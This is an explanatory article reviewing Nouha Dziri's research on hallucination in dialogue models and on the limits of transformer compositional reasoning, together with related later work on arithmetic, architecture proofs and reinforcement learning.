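# Nouha Dziri on the limits of transformer reasoning and the safety of language models

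## Dziri's career and her early research on why chatbots invent facts

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies where large language models (LLMs) fail and why. She earned her doctorate at the University of Alberta in 2022 with research on how to make chatbots hallucinate less, according to a speaker's biography from the University of Pittsburgh. She also spent time at Microsoft Research, Google Research and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. She then joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle where, according to her website, she co-led safety and post-training (the stages after a model's initial training on raw text) for OLMo, an LLM that Ai2 develops openly.

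Her current employer is less clear. A January 2026 copy of her site still lists Ai2. In *Towards Trustworthy LLMs*, his notes on a keynote she gave that April, Bochman (2026) places her at Cohere Labs. A September 2026 copy of Mila's *Nouha Dziri* page describes her as an independent visiting researcher and lists no employer.

Dziri is best known for "Faith and Fate" (2023), which argued that transformers, the networks behind nearly all LLMs, are matching familiar patterns when they seem to be reasoning. Her research on hallucination came earlier.

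### Some basic concepts

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text; a program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The program can either take the most likely piece every time or draw at random from several likely ones, and this choice affects hallucination. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task, so that its predictions move towards those examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead scores answers the model produces and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A question is out-of-distribution if it differs in kind or difficulty from what the model was trained on.

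Dziri's *Publications* lists two forerunners of her hallucination research, both from 2019: a way to measure whether a chatbot's replies cohere with the conversation, and a system for keeping replies on topic. From 2021, her papers mostly concern knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which a system receives the conversation so far and a piece of source material, often a few sentences from Wikipedia, and has to base its reply on that source. Here, "hallucination" means a reply containing information the source does not support, whether or not that information is true.

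### The audit of the training data

Most earlier attempts to cure hallucination had altered the model. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, looked instead at the conversations on which researchers trained such models. They chose three English datasets that paid online workers had written:

- Wizard of Wikipedia, in which a "wizard" tells an "apprentice" about a topic, using a Wikipedia snippet
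- CMU-DoG, which consists of conversations about films, based on sections of Wikipedia articles
- TopicalChat, which covers many subjects and draws on Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles

Two linguists read samples of 200 human-written replies and compared each reply with its source. They labelled a reply as entailed (the source supports all of it), hallucinated, partly hallucinated, generic (such as "Sounds good") or uncooperative (faithful to the source but not a proper answer to the other speaker). They also recorded each reply's speech act, such as stating a fact, disclosing an opinion or asking a question. Their labels agreed closely. Four trained crowdworkers then labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia.

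The linguists found unsupported material in more than 60% of replies in every dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia the figure was 62%, and most of those replies mixed supported and unsupported content. The figure was 74.4% in the larger sample. In CMU-DoG, 61.4% of replies were hallucinated outright, and the source fully supported only 16.2%.

One exchange from CMU-DoG concerns *The Social Network*. The source passage covers Mark Zuckerberg's break-up, the Facemash site he built at Harvard, his academic probation and the approach from the Winklevoss twins, but it has no cast list. One speaker says they dislike Facebook as a company. The other replies that the film shows Facebook's founding and the lawsuits that followed, and adds that Justin Timberlake is in it. This is true, but under the audit's rules it is still a hallucination because nothing in the passage supports it. In fine-tuning, the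 passage and the conversation are the input and this reply is the target. Since the passage doesn't point to Timberlake, training can only fit the reply better by making names from outside the passage more probable.

The team next fine-tuned three systems on each dataset and had the same linguists label 200 replies from each. GPT-2 was a general-purpose language model. DoHA used separate attention mechanisms for the source and the conversation. CTRL was a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steered it towards objective sentences close to the source. The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly unsupported.

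| Origin of the reply | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models amplify the hallucination in their training data, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, which shows a rise of 15 points or more on all three datasets. But with 200 replies on each side of the comparison, a gap of less than about nine points could be chance. DoHA's gaps on two of the datasets and CTRL's small increases fall within that range. CTRL avoided amplifying hallucination on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42% of its replies there were uncooperative, and most of those copied large chunks of the source with little regard to the conversation.

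In all three datasets, at least half of the hallucinations were disclosures, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experiences, so "more than 60% hallucinated" does not mean that 60% of the replies had their facts wrong. A crowdworker who says that they love science fiction is just chatting, but the audit counts the sentence as a hallucination because it is false when a chatbot produces it.

So the paper's answer to the question in its subtitle was that both the datasets and the models were to blame. It listed several possible causes in the models but did not test them: errors that build up as a model conditions on its own earlier words, a training objective that demands high probability for every example, including the bad ones, biases from internet text, and random sampling. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) had already provided some evidence about sampling. It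 used one fine-tuned GPT-2 model and changed only how the program picked each next piece of text. Annotators found hallucinations in about 21% of replies when the program always took the most likely piece, and in 40% when it drew at random from the twenty most likely. Because the data and the model were the same in both cases, the data cannot fully explain the hallucinations.

### Can a program measure faithfulness?

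Labelling replies by hand is slow, so researchers would like to automate it. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark called BEGIN to test how well existing automatic measures work. Human annotators labelled about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems as fully supported, not fully supported or generic, and the team compared these labels with the automatic scores.

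The measures depended heavily on word overlap. On every overlap or similarity measure tested, replies that copied phrases from the source but added something unsupported scored higher on average than faithful paraphrases. The team also trained classifiers to predict the three labels. None scored above 46% on F1, which combines precision and recall, while human annotators had a precision of over 95% against the majority vote. The measures did worse on the two datasets with long sources, where they gave supported and unsupported replies nearly the same scores. TopicalChat sources average 271 words, compared with 27 for Wizard of Wikipedia snippets. Generic replies such as "I'm not sure about that" had lower median scores on the overlap and similarity measures than replies with invented content.

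Given these results, I would put more weight on human ratings than on automatic scores when judging any cure for hallucination.

### Three ways to reduce hallucination

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) changes the training data by having hired workers correct conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers rewrote 84.7% of the wizard's replies. In one conversation, the apprentice is afraid of sharks and asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally said it loved to surf, but in the corrected version it explains that it is a bot and cannot surf, then uses the snippet to describe how surfers ride a wave. When the snippet held no answer, the workers had the wizard admit this and offer something relevant from the source.

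In a check of 500 corrected replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. The team then fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on each version. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original and in 23.2% after training on FaithDial, which is about a third of the size. Also training the model to tell faithful replies from corrupted ones lowered the rate to 19.9%. The benefit carried over to other sources. On TopicalChat, a model trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for one trained on TopicalChat itself.

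This is good evidence that bad data causes hallucination. But only 5.6% of the checked FaithDial replies were unfaithful, and the models trained on FaithDial still hallucinated about a fifth of the time, so most of the remaining hallucinations must have had another cause.

Neural Path Hunter corrects a chatbot's replies without changing the underlying model. It relies on a knowledge graph, a network of facts in the form "*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl". A component called the critic flags names in a reply that look wrong. The system blanks them out, uses the surrounding conversation to work out what kind of entity belongs in each gap, and searches the nearby part of the graph for the best match. In one example, GPT-2 credited Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, and the system replaced them with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. Dziri and colleagues reported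 a relative improvement of 20.35% on an automatic measure of faithfulness and 39.98% in human evaluation. The method can fix only wrong names, and it needs a graph that covers the subject.

Elastic Weight Removal changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Daheim, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation*, first fine-tuned a model on ordinary dialogue, then trained a copy of it on hallucinated replies. The difference between the two shows, weight by weight, what learning to hallucinate changed. An older technique simply subtracts a multiple of that difference from the original model. Daheim and colleagues argued that some weights matter more to the bad behaviour than others, and used this rule for each weight:

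new weight = (a·w − b·d) / (a + b)

Here w is the original weight and d is the change that came from training on hallucinations. The number a estimates how much the weight matters to ordinary dialogue, and b estimates how much it matters to hallucination. Both are based on how much the model's predictions change when the weight changes slightly, and the researchers scale each by a constant they choose. If b is close to zero, the weight stays as it was. The method made replies more faithful in both automatic and human evaluation. It could also make the model copy from its source, so the team added a second correction from a model trained on paraphrased replies.

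### The dispute over causes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a different explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showing mathematically that a model would make errors even if its training data contained none.

Their argument turns a language model into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some erroneous, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts statements badly in this way, it must also generate bad ones:

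error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / erroneous statements) − δ

The term δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. The ratio is also small for facts like birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

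Post-training could in principle teach a language model to say "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which Dziri co-wrote, but they suspected that even under its scoring guide, a fair answer containing a hallucination could score higher than an admission of ignorance. They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in advance. For example, a test that tells models to answer only when more than 90% confident should deduct nine points for a wrong answer.

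The two accounts disagree most about how much clean data can reduce hallucination. *FaithDial* presents better data as the solution, while Kalai and colleagues argue that a calibrated pretrained model will make some errors on arbitrary facts however clean its data is. Models trained on FaithDial still hallucinate at times, which is consistent with the second view but does not confirm it. Those models had the relevant source in their input, whereas the birthday argument is about facts that a model has to recall.

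Kalai and colleagues also define hallucination differently, as a plausible falsehood, so the remark about Timberlake would not count. An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala differs even more from Dziri's usage. According to *Innovation* (2026), a "fact" in that framework is anything that belongs to the distribution of documents from which the training data come, with no separate test of truth. A model that reproduced the crowdworkers' unsupported remarks would be stating facts by that definition, even though it would be hallucinating by the definition used in the audit.

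The accounts are compatible on other points. Kalai and colleagues accept that models repeat errors in their training data, and they list out-of-distribution questions as a further cause. Dziri and her colleagues never claimed in their audit that data explained everything. Both lines of work also found that systems get too little credit for admitting ignorance. BEGIN showed that automatic measures ranked "I'm not sure" below invented content, four years before Kalai and colleagues made a similar complaint about benchmarks. FaithDial gave models examples of such admissions, and its best model handled 83.2% of unanswerable questions appropriately, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data.

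The rates in the 2022 audit describe small models that nobody would now use as a chatbot, but hallucination persisted in much stronger ones. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of his dissertation, without web search, and none gave the right title or year. Newer models have since replaced these, so the spot checks give no error rate for today's systems. They do show that step-by-step reasoning can fix some mistakes but not others. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, counted them reliably by spelling the word letter by letter. R1 still got the dissertation wrong, because reasoning can't supply a title that the model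 has not learned.

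## The case that transformers match patterns instead of reasoning

Spelling out a word and counting its Ds is a procedure that gives the right number for a word of any length if each step is done correctly. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues asked whether transformers learn general procedures like this or only to produce answers that resemble ones they have seen.

Dziri and her colleagues proposed two hypotheses. One is that a transformer solves a multi-step problem by recalling pieces of computation from its training data and joining them, which works until a problem needs unfamiliar pieces. The other is that small errors compound over a long computation, so accuracy collapses as problems get more complex. They noted that a transformer with suitable weights could in theory solve all the tasks they studied, but they doubted that training finds those weights.

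### Turning a problem into a graph

The team described each procedure as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and every arrow leads from one value to another that depends on it. When 7 × 49 is done by long multiplication, the inputs are 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so we write down 3 and carry 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carried 6 makes 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343.

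The reasoning depth of a graph is the number of arrows on the longest path from an input to the answer. Here that path runs 9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343, so the depth is 4. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider, and a wider graph has more intermediate values to keep track of at once. A scratchpad is the same graph written out as text, with each value after the ones it depends on.

The team chose three compositional tasks:

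- Multiplication, with up to five digits in each number.
- Einstein's puzzle, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives in each house and what car, sport or pet goes with them. Each step in the graph fills at least one more cell of a table.
- A dynamic programming problem, which is to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible without picking two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best choice is 3 and 5. The standard method works backwards from the end of the list, storing the best total available from each position onwards.

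### What the 2023 models could and couldn't do

The team ran its tests between January and May 2023. *Faith and fate* (2023), Dziri's summary for Ai2, reported that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit by four-digit ones. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) reported that GPT-4 solved all versions of Einstein's puzzle with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each.

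The team put worked solutions in GPT-4's prompt to show it how the method works. Its accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 59% to 92% but stayed near zero on the hardest problems.

To test whether a lack of practice explained the failures, the team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, 142,000 dynamic programming problems and 41,000 puzzles, with a separate model for each task. These models were nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes they had trained on. But the multiplication model scored 2% on four-digit by three-digit problems, even though its training had included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, among others.

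Fine-tuning on scratchpads, which showed the model every intermediate step, gave the same result, with near-perfect accuracy on problems of familiar sizes and failure on larger ones. The team also trained GPT-3 for much longer to see whether it would show "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It did not after 60 passes through the plain answers, which cost $50,000, or after 40 passes through the scratchpads, which cost $40,000. These runs don't rule grokking out, since the experiments that first showed it ran for thousands of passes.

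The drop in accuracy from nearly perfect to 2% is the strongest part of the case. Multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one takes more steps than multiplying two three-digit numbers, but the steps are of the same kind. A pupil who had learned the method would be slower and make a few more mistakes, but it is hard to see how their accuracy could fall that far.

In a control experiment, the team trained the older model GPT-2 XL from scratch with each digit as its own unit, because LLMs often read several digits as a single unit, which might make arithmetic harder. After training on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four, the model still failed on three-digit by three-digit problems, so it had not learned multiplication even within its training range. This complicates the pattern-matching case because it looks like a failure of training more than one of generalisation.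 UChicago Data Science later reported that a two-layer transformer which had failed under standard training reached 99% accuracy after one change to its training objective.

### Getting part of the answer without doing the sum

Models that got a product wrong often still had its first and last digits right. Dziri and colleagues explained this with relative information gain, a measure of how much some of the input tells us about part of the answer:

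relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of an output digit Y, which measures our uncertainty about Y. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the input digits X. A score of 0 means that X doesn't help predict Y, and a score of 1 means that X determines Y.

The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. For example, 1,234 × 5,678 must end in 2, because 4 × 8 = 32. The two last digits together score 1, while either one alone scores 0.223. A model that has memorised the answer for each of the 100 possible pairs of last digits can get the last digit of any product right, however long the numbers are. The first digits of the two numbers together score about 0.79 for the first digit of the product. For the second-to-last digit, no pair of input digits scores more than about 0.11.

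The measure thus predicts which parts of an answer a model can get by a shortcut, and the team found those shortcuts in every setting, with and without scratchpads. The pattern also held in dynamic programming, where the first number in the list scores 0.69 as a predictor of whether it belongs in the best selection, and models predicted that entry most reliably.

I think a correct first digit in a product is better evidence of a shortcut than a correct last digit. Long multiplication produces the last digit at the start, so a model that followed the method and made a mistake later would still get that digit right. The first digit comes at the end, after all the carrying, so a model that gets it right but gets the middle digits wrong has probably estimated it.

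Dziri wrote that there is nothing wrong with shortcuts, which people use all the time. But in her view, people can tell when a shortcut is appropriate, and LLMs seem unable to.

### The evidence for subgraph matching

Shortcuts explain partly correct answers. The team then tried to explain fully correct ones by checking how much of the computation had appeared in training. They took each value in a model's working, together with all the steps leading to it, and counted how often that exact computation occurred in the training data. In both multiplication and dynamic programming, these computations occurred significantly more often when the final answer was correct. Gallagher (2024), in *Faith and Fate*, a commentary for the research lab Answer.AI, gives the example of a model computing 7 × 49, which may get the 7 × 4 part right just by remembering that 7 × 4 = 28.

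However, wrong answers would tend to get lower counts in this comparison even if the model had learned the general method and made occasional mistakes. By the paper's formal definition, the pieces come from the graph the model wrote, including any mistakes. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 53, neither that step nor anything built on it can match a correct solution in the training data. The count also includes only exact repeats, while the theory is about looser matching. Gallagher found the theory helpful but called it a starting point, and asked what kind of approximate matching it involves.

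Another result is harder to explain without memorisation or shortcuts. In four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working, so the model can't have got them just by following the steps it wrote down. Dziri and colleagues suggested that the same questions and answers had often appeared in its original training data.

*Faith and Fate* describes four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems as unseen in training. This is true of the GPT-3 model fine-tuned on scratchpads, whose examples stopped at three digits by two, but the model fine-tuned on plain answers had seen problems of that size. The 82.3% is a share of correct answers only. Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar sizes, so the figure describes the model's occasional successes there.

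The team also sorted the mistakes into three types. If a model working on 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 53, it makes a local error, which is a wrong step applied to correct inputs. If it then carries the 5 and writes 28 + 5 = 33, it makes a propagation error, which is a correct step applied to a wrong value. If it writes 28 + 5 = 34 instead, it makes a restoration error, reaching the correct value by a wrong step.

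Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the dynamic programming task, which again suggests memorised answers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones, and the share of fully correct values fell from almost all near the start of the graph to almost none at its deepest levels. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models can perform single steps but fail to plan and combine them. I find this unconvincing, because a model that planned the whole calculation properly but got one early step wrong would also produce a string of propagation errors.

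Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that their scratchpad evidence is correlational. They had no access to the models' internal activations, so they couldn't check which parts of the earlier text a model was using when it wrote a number. Cost also limited their experiments. They estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on every problem up to five digits by five would have cost $12 million, or $700 million with scratchpads. They invited groups with more resources to extend the experiments.

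### How errors accumulate

The second hypothesis rests on a short probability argument. Suppose that a task repeats the same kind of step n times, and let s(n) be the probability that the result is correct after n steps. If the model's current value is correct, the next step fails with probability e. If it is wrong, the next step produces a correct value with probability at most c.

There are two ways to be correct after step n. Either the model was correct before and the step succeeded, which has probability (1 − e)·s(n−1), or it was wrong before and recovered, which has probability at most c·(1 − s(n−1)). Adding the two gives:

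s(n) ≤ (1 − e − c)·s(n−1) + c

Since the first step succeeds with probability 1 − e, applying this inequality repeatedly gives:

s(n) ≤ c/(c + e) + (1 − e − c)^(n−1) · (1 − e − c/(c + e))

The second term shrinks exponentially as n grows, which leaves a long-run ceiling of c/(c + e). Some example values show how much the result depends on e and c:

| Chance that a step fails (e) | Chance of recovery (c) | Maximum success after 100 steps | Long-run ceiling |
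|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 99% | 91% |

With a 1% error rate and almost no recovery, a model fails most 100-step tasks. If it recovers from a wrong state 5% of the time, the upper limit on its accuracy rises to 83%. So the pessimistic conclusion holds only if recovery is rare compared with error.

Dziri and colleagues argued that a model is unlikely to recover from an error when many results are possible, because a step applied to a wrong value can produce the right result only by chance. If errors are spread evenly over the possible results, the chance of recovery, c, is roughly the error rate, e, divided by the number of results. That makes sense for a model that never rechecks its earlier steps. But a model can also recover by rereading its work and fixing the mistake, and the argument from chance puts no limit on how often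 that happens.

Self-Refine, a 2023 method that Dziri co-developed, had already provided some evidence that models could improve their own work. An LLM criticises its own output and then revises it, which improved performance by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematical reasoning. *Faith and Fate* itself recommends refinement methods, and later reasoning models go further by checking their work within a long chain of thought.

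The error rate matters just as much. Without recovery, a model that makes errors on 1% of steps has an even chance of success after about 69 steps. At 0.01%, that rises to about 6,900 steps. The argument treats the error rate as a constant, so we can't use it to predict whether better training will reduce that rate.

A companion result covers steps done side by side, such as the separate rows of a long multiplication. If each row is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, all n rows are right with probability (1 − e)^n. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model that has trouble with 7 × 8 is likely to get it wrong in every row that uses it.

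Dziri and colleagues pointed out that both results apply to any system that performs well but imperfectly on reasoning tasks. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to think that transformers are worse than other systems, including people working by hand. The evidence for that comes from the experiments, which showed that the models of early 2023 made many errors and seldom recovered.

### Two related findings

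Dziri also co-wrote two papers in 2023 that found a similar gap outside arithmetic. In *What it can create, it may not understand*, the abstract of a talk at Cambridge, Dziri (2024) presented the first paper alongside subgraph matching as evidence that we should be careful about comparing AI with human intelligence.

People can usually understand the kind of work they are able to produce. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that generative models are different, because training rewards them directly for producing expert-like output and only indirectly for understanding it. In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did each language task twice, once by writing a response and once by choosing the correct response from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one model beat humans at writing but did worse than them at choosing. Both models did so on seven datasets.

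The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. On XSUM, a summarisation dataset, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were hard to rule out. Human accuracy stayed high throughout. The team built hard options for only two language datasets, however, and GPT-4 did much better on the other one, FaithDial.

In a second experiment, West and colleagues asked models about text the models had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. Human readers did better than the models at these questions. The researchers did not test people on their own writing, but assumed that they would be nearly perfect.

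In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), Qiu, Jiang and colleagues studied whether GPT-4 could work out a rule from examples. GPT-4 proposed rules, a conventional program tested them against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one based on its mistakes. One of the four datasets, MiniSCAN, gives the model 14 commands with the action sequences they stand for, and the model has to infer the grammar that links them.

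When GPT-4 answered MiniSCAN questions directly, it got 61.7% of individual items right but never got every item in a task right. This suggests that it was not applying one consistent rule. When it proposed and revised rules for a program to apply, it got every item right in up to 95% of tasks. Qiu and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply its rules itself, and the share of tasks solved fell from over 80% to almost zero.

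Qiu and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4 did not understand the rules it proposed. The size of the gap puzzled them, although they had not expected a language model to apply rules as well as a program does. But applying a MiniSCAN rule takes many nested steps, so the drop could also come from the kind of accumulated error described above.

### What Dziri takes from the results

Dziri told Quanta Magazine in January 2025 that on hard tasks, LLMs might be unable to reason beyond what they saw in training, or might produce an approximation that could be wrong. She argued that if they were truly reasoning about multiplication, "they should get the implicit algorithm", but her team had not seen them do so. On Einstein's puzzle, she described the model as "mimicking something that it has seen" without fully understanding it.

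The article went further than Dziri, stating that her team had shown LLMs trained only to predict the next word to be "fundamentally limited" on compositional tasks. Her "might" is closer to the evidence, because the mathematical argument depends heavily on models rarely recovering from their errors. She kept working on the question, and her website lists a September 2025 talk called "Limits of Transformers in Reasoning".

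She also told Quanta that the general public doesn't care whether a chatbot is really reasoning. She thought it mattered a great deal for the people who build these systems, because researchers who understand how models perform a task can probably fix the failures, which are otherwise very hard to do anything about.

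## Whether the limits have survived newer models

A better training recipe might fix these failures if the network could do the computation but training never finds the right weights, but no recipe will help if the transformer design rules the computation out.

### Is the limit in the architecture?

While Dziri's team was finishing "Faith and Fate", Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou were looking for a mathematical reason why LLMs fail to combine facts. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), they studied function composition, which means looking something up and then using the result for a second lookup. For example, a prompt might list everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then ask for the profession of John's mother.

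Their first proof covers a transformer with a single layer. Such a layer gathers information through attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the text. However long the list of professions is, it can add only a fixed number of bits to those averages. With H heads that each produce d numbers at p bits of precision, the list contributes H(d + 1)p bits. But there are n^n ways to match n people with n professions, and telling them all apart takes n log n bits (with logarithms to base 2). The layer must therefore get some questions wrong whenever

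H(d + 1)p < n log n

With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is about 198,000 bits, so the proof applies to lists of more than roughly 14,000 people. Peng and colleagues also derived a minimum error rate for random lists and questions. This minimum is about 18% for a list twice that long and never exceeds a third.

Peng and colleagues used a different argument for modern LLMs, which have scores of layers. A program can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Under a widely accepted but unproved conjecture, no program with so little memory can solve certain general problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary arithmetic circuit. They believed this explained much of what "Faith and Fate" found, since long multiplication is one such circuit.

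That explanation doesn't hold for multiplication. Arbitrary circuits may be hard to evaluate, but the one for multiplication is easy because a program can work through the columns one by one, storing only its place and a running total, which both fit in logarithmic memory. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a transformer that multiplies.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, removed the need for a conjecture. They proved that a transformer with L layers cannot perform a certain sequence of L dependent lookups if

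Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. The exponent shrinks so fast that for two layers with the head sizes above, the prompt would need more than 10^1,355 pieces of text before the theorem applied. So a limit exists, but it can't be why GPT-4 failed at four-digit multiplication. One extra layer is also enough to make the same task easy.

These proofs concern transformers that must answer immediately. Chen and colleagues also showed that a one-layer transformer can do their task if it writes out L intermediate steps. They cite earlier proofs that transformers with a chain of thought can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm. Haotian Ye, who worked on the theory of chain of thought as an undergraduate, cautioned in Quanta Magazine that real models may not do everything the theory allows, because that depends on how developers train them.

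Some failures at arithmetic came from how researchers presented the numbers. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish, Bansal and colleagues labelled each digit with its place in the number, so that the model could line up units with units and tens with tens. During training they started the labels at a random point between 1 and 100, so that the model saw high labels even in short numbers. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the model added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the labels, according to Quanta Magazine. But in multiplication, McLeish and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy only for numbers of up to 15 digits, the longest used in training.

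Changing the training helped more with multiplication. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Yejin Choi (who also co-wrote "Faith and Fate") and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a model far smaller than GPT-4, on problems with every step written out. They then deleted the steps a few at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until the model went straight from question to answer. The table shows accuracy by the number of digits in each factor.

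| Model and method | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4, five worked examples in the prompt | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues trained and tested on problems of the same size, so their result doesn't show whether a model can solve problems larger than those it was trained on. It does weaken the argument Dziri and colleagues made in 2023 that correct answers with faulty working are a sign of memorisation. A network that can multiply without writing out intermediate steps might also write steps that differ from its internal computation.

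In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of a two-layer transformer trained in this way. To get one digit of a product, we add the digit products in its column, add the carry, and keep the last digit of the total. For 12 × 34, the column totals from right to left are 8, 10 and 4 (3 plus a carry of 1), which gives 408. The network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, and its second layer collected the results needed for each column.

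With ordinary training on questions and answers, the same network solved fewer than 1% of four-digit by four-digit problems, and a 12-layer version did no better. The network quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, then the third from last, but never the four in between. This fits the shortcuts described in "Faith and Fate", which also worked best at the two ends of a product. Bai and colleagues then added a requirement that the network's internal state predict each column's running total, which is the change to the training objective that UChicago Data Science reported. With this change, the network learned to multiply without being trained on any worked steps.

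Two layers are therefore enough at this size, but ordinary training fails to find the right weights. Dziri and colleagues had suspected this in 2023.

Their most striking result, however, was the collapse on problems larger than those in training. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, got a standard transformer with 14 million parameters past this barrier by having it learn from its own answers:

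1. They trained five copies, from different random starting points, on worked multiplications of up to five digits by five.
2. The copies attempted slightly larger problems, with one factor a digit longer.
3. The researchers kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed on it, and threw out suspiciously short answers, which had usually skipped steps.
4. They trained the copies on what was left and moved on to larger problems.

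The copies averaged 31% accuracy on five-digit by six-digit problems, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both filters and a faster schedule, the models reached perfect accuracy on ten-digit by ten-digit problems after 19 rounds. Without filtering, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was only 13.7% after seven rounds, because the models were training on their own wrong answers.

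The models did train on the larger problems, so this isn't strictly extrapolation, but nobody gave them the correct answers. They only had to generalise slightly beyond their training, and the voting corrected errors that the pessimistic argument of 2023 depended on going uncorrected.

Other designs may extrapolate further. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) tested Mamba, a state-space model, which keeps a compact memory of the text instead of looking back over all of it as a transformer does. With chain of thought and tool use, Mamba trained on a first factor of up to 20 digits could multiply numbers of up to 1,000 digits. Transformers trained on the same worked examples generally extrapolated less well. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of text. Multiplication needs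 only local steps when it is laid out as a two-dimensional grid of digit products, and a network with 321 parameters can do it in that form.

### Can reinforcement learning teach a new procedure?

RL also trains a model on its own attempts, so it may not be able to teach the model to do anything it couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that it can't. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. RL-trained models solved more problems when k was small, but with enough attempts the original models matched or beat them.

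The choice of k matters because a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on one attempt but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128. If RL raises that 2% to 90%, the model becomes much more useful without learning to solve anything new. On this view, RL only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve.

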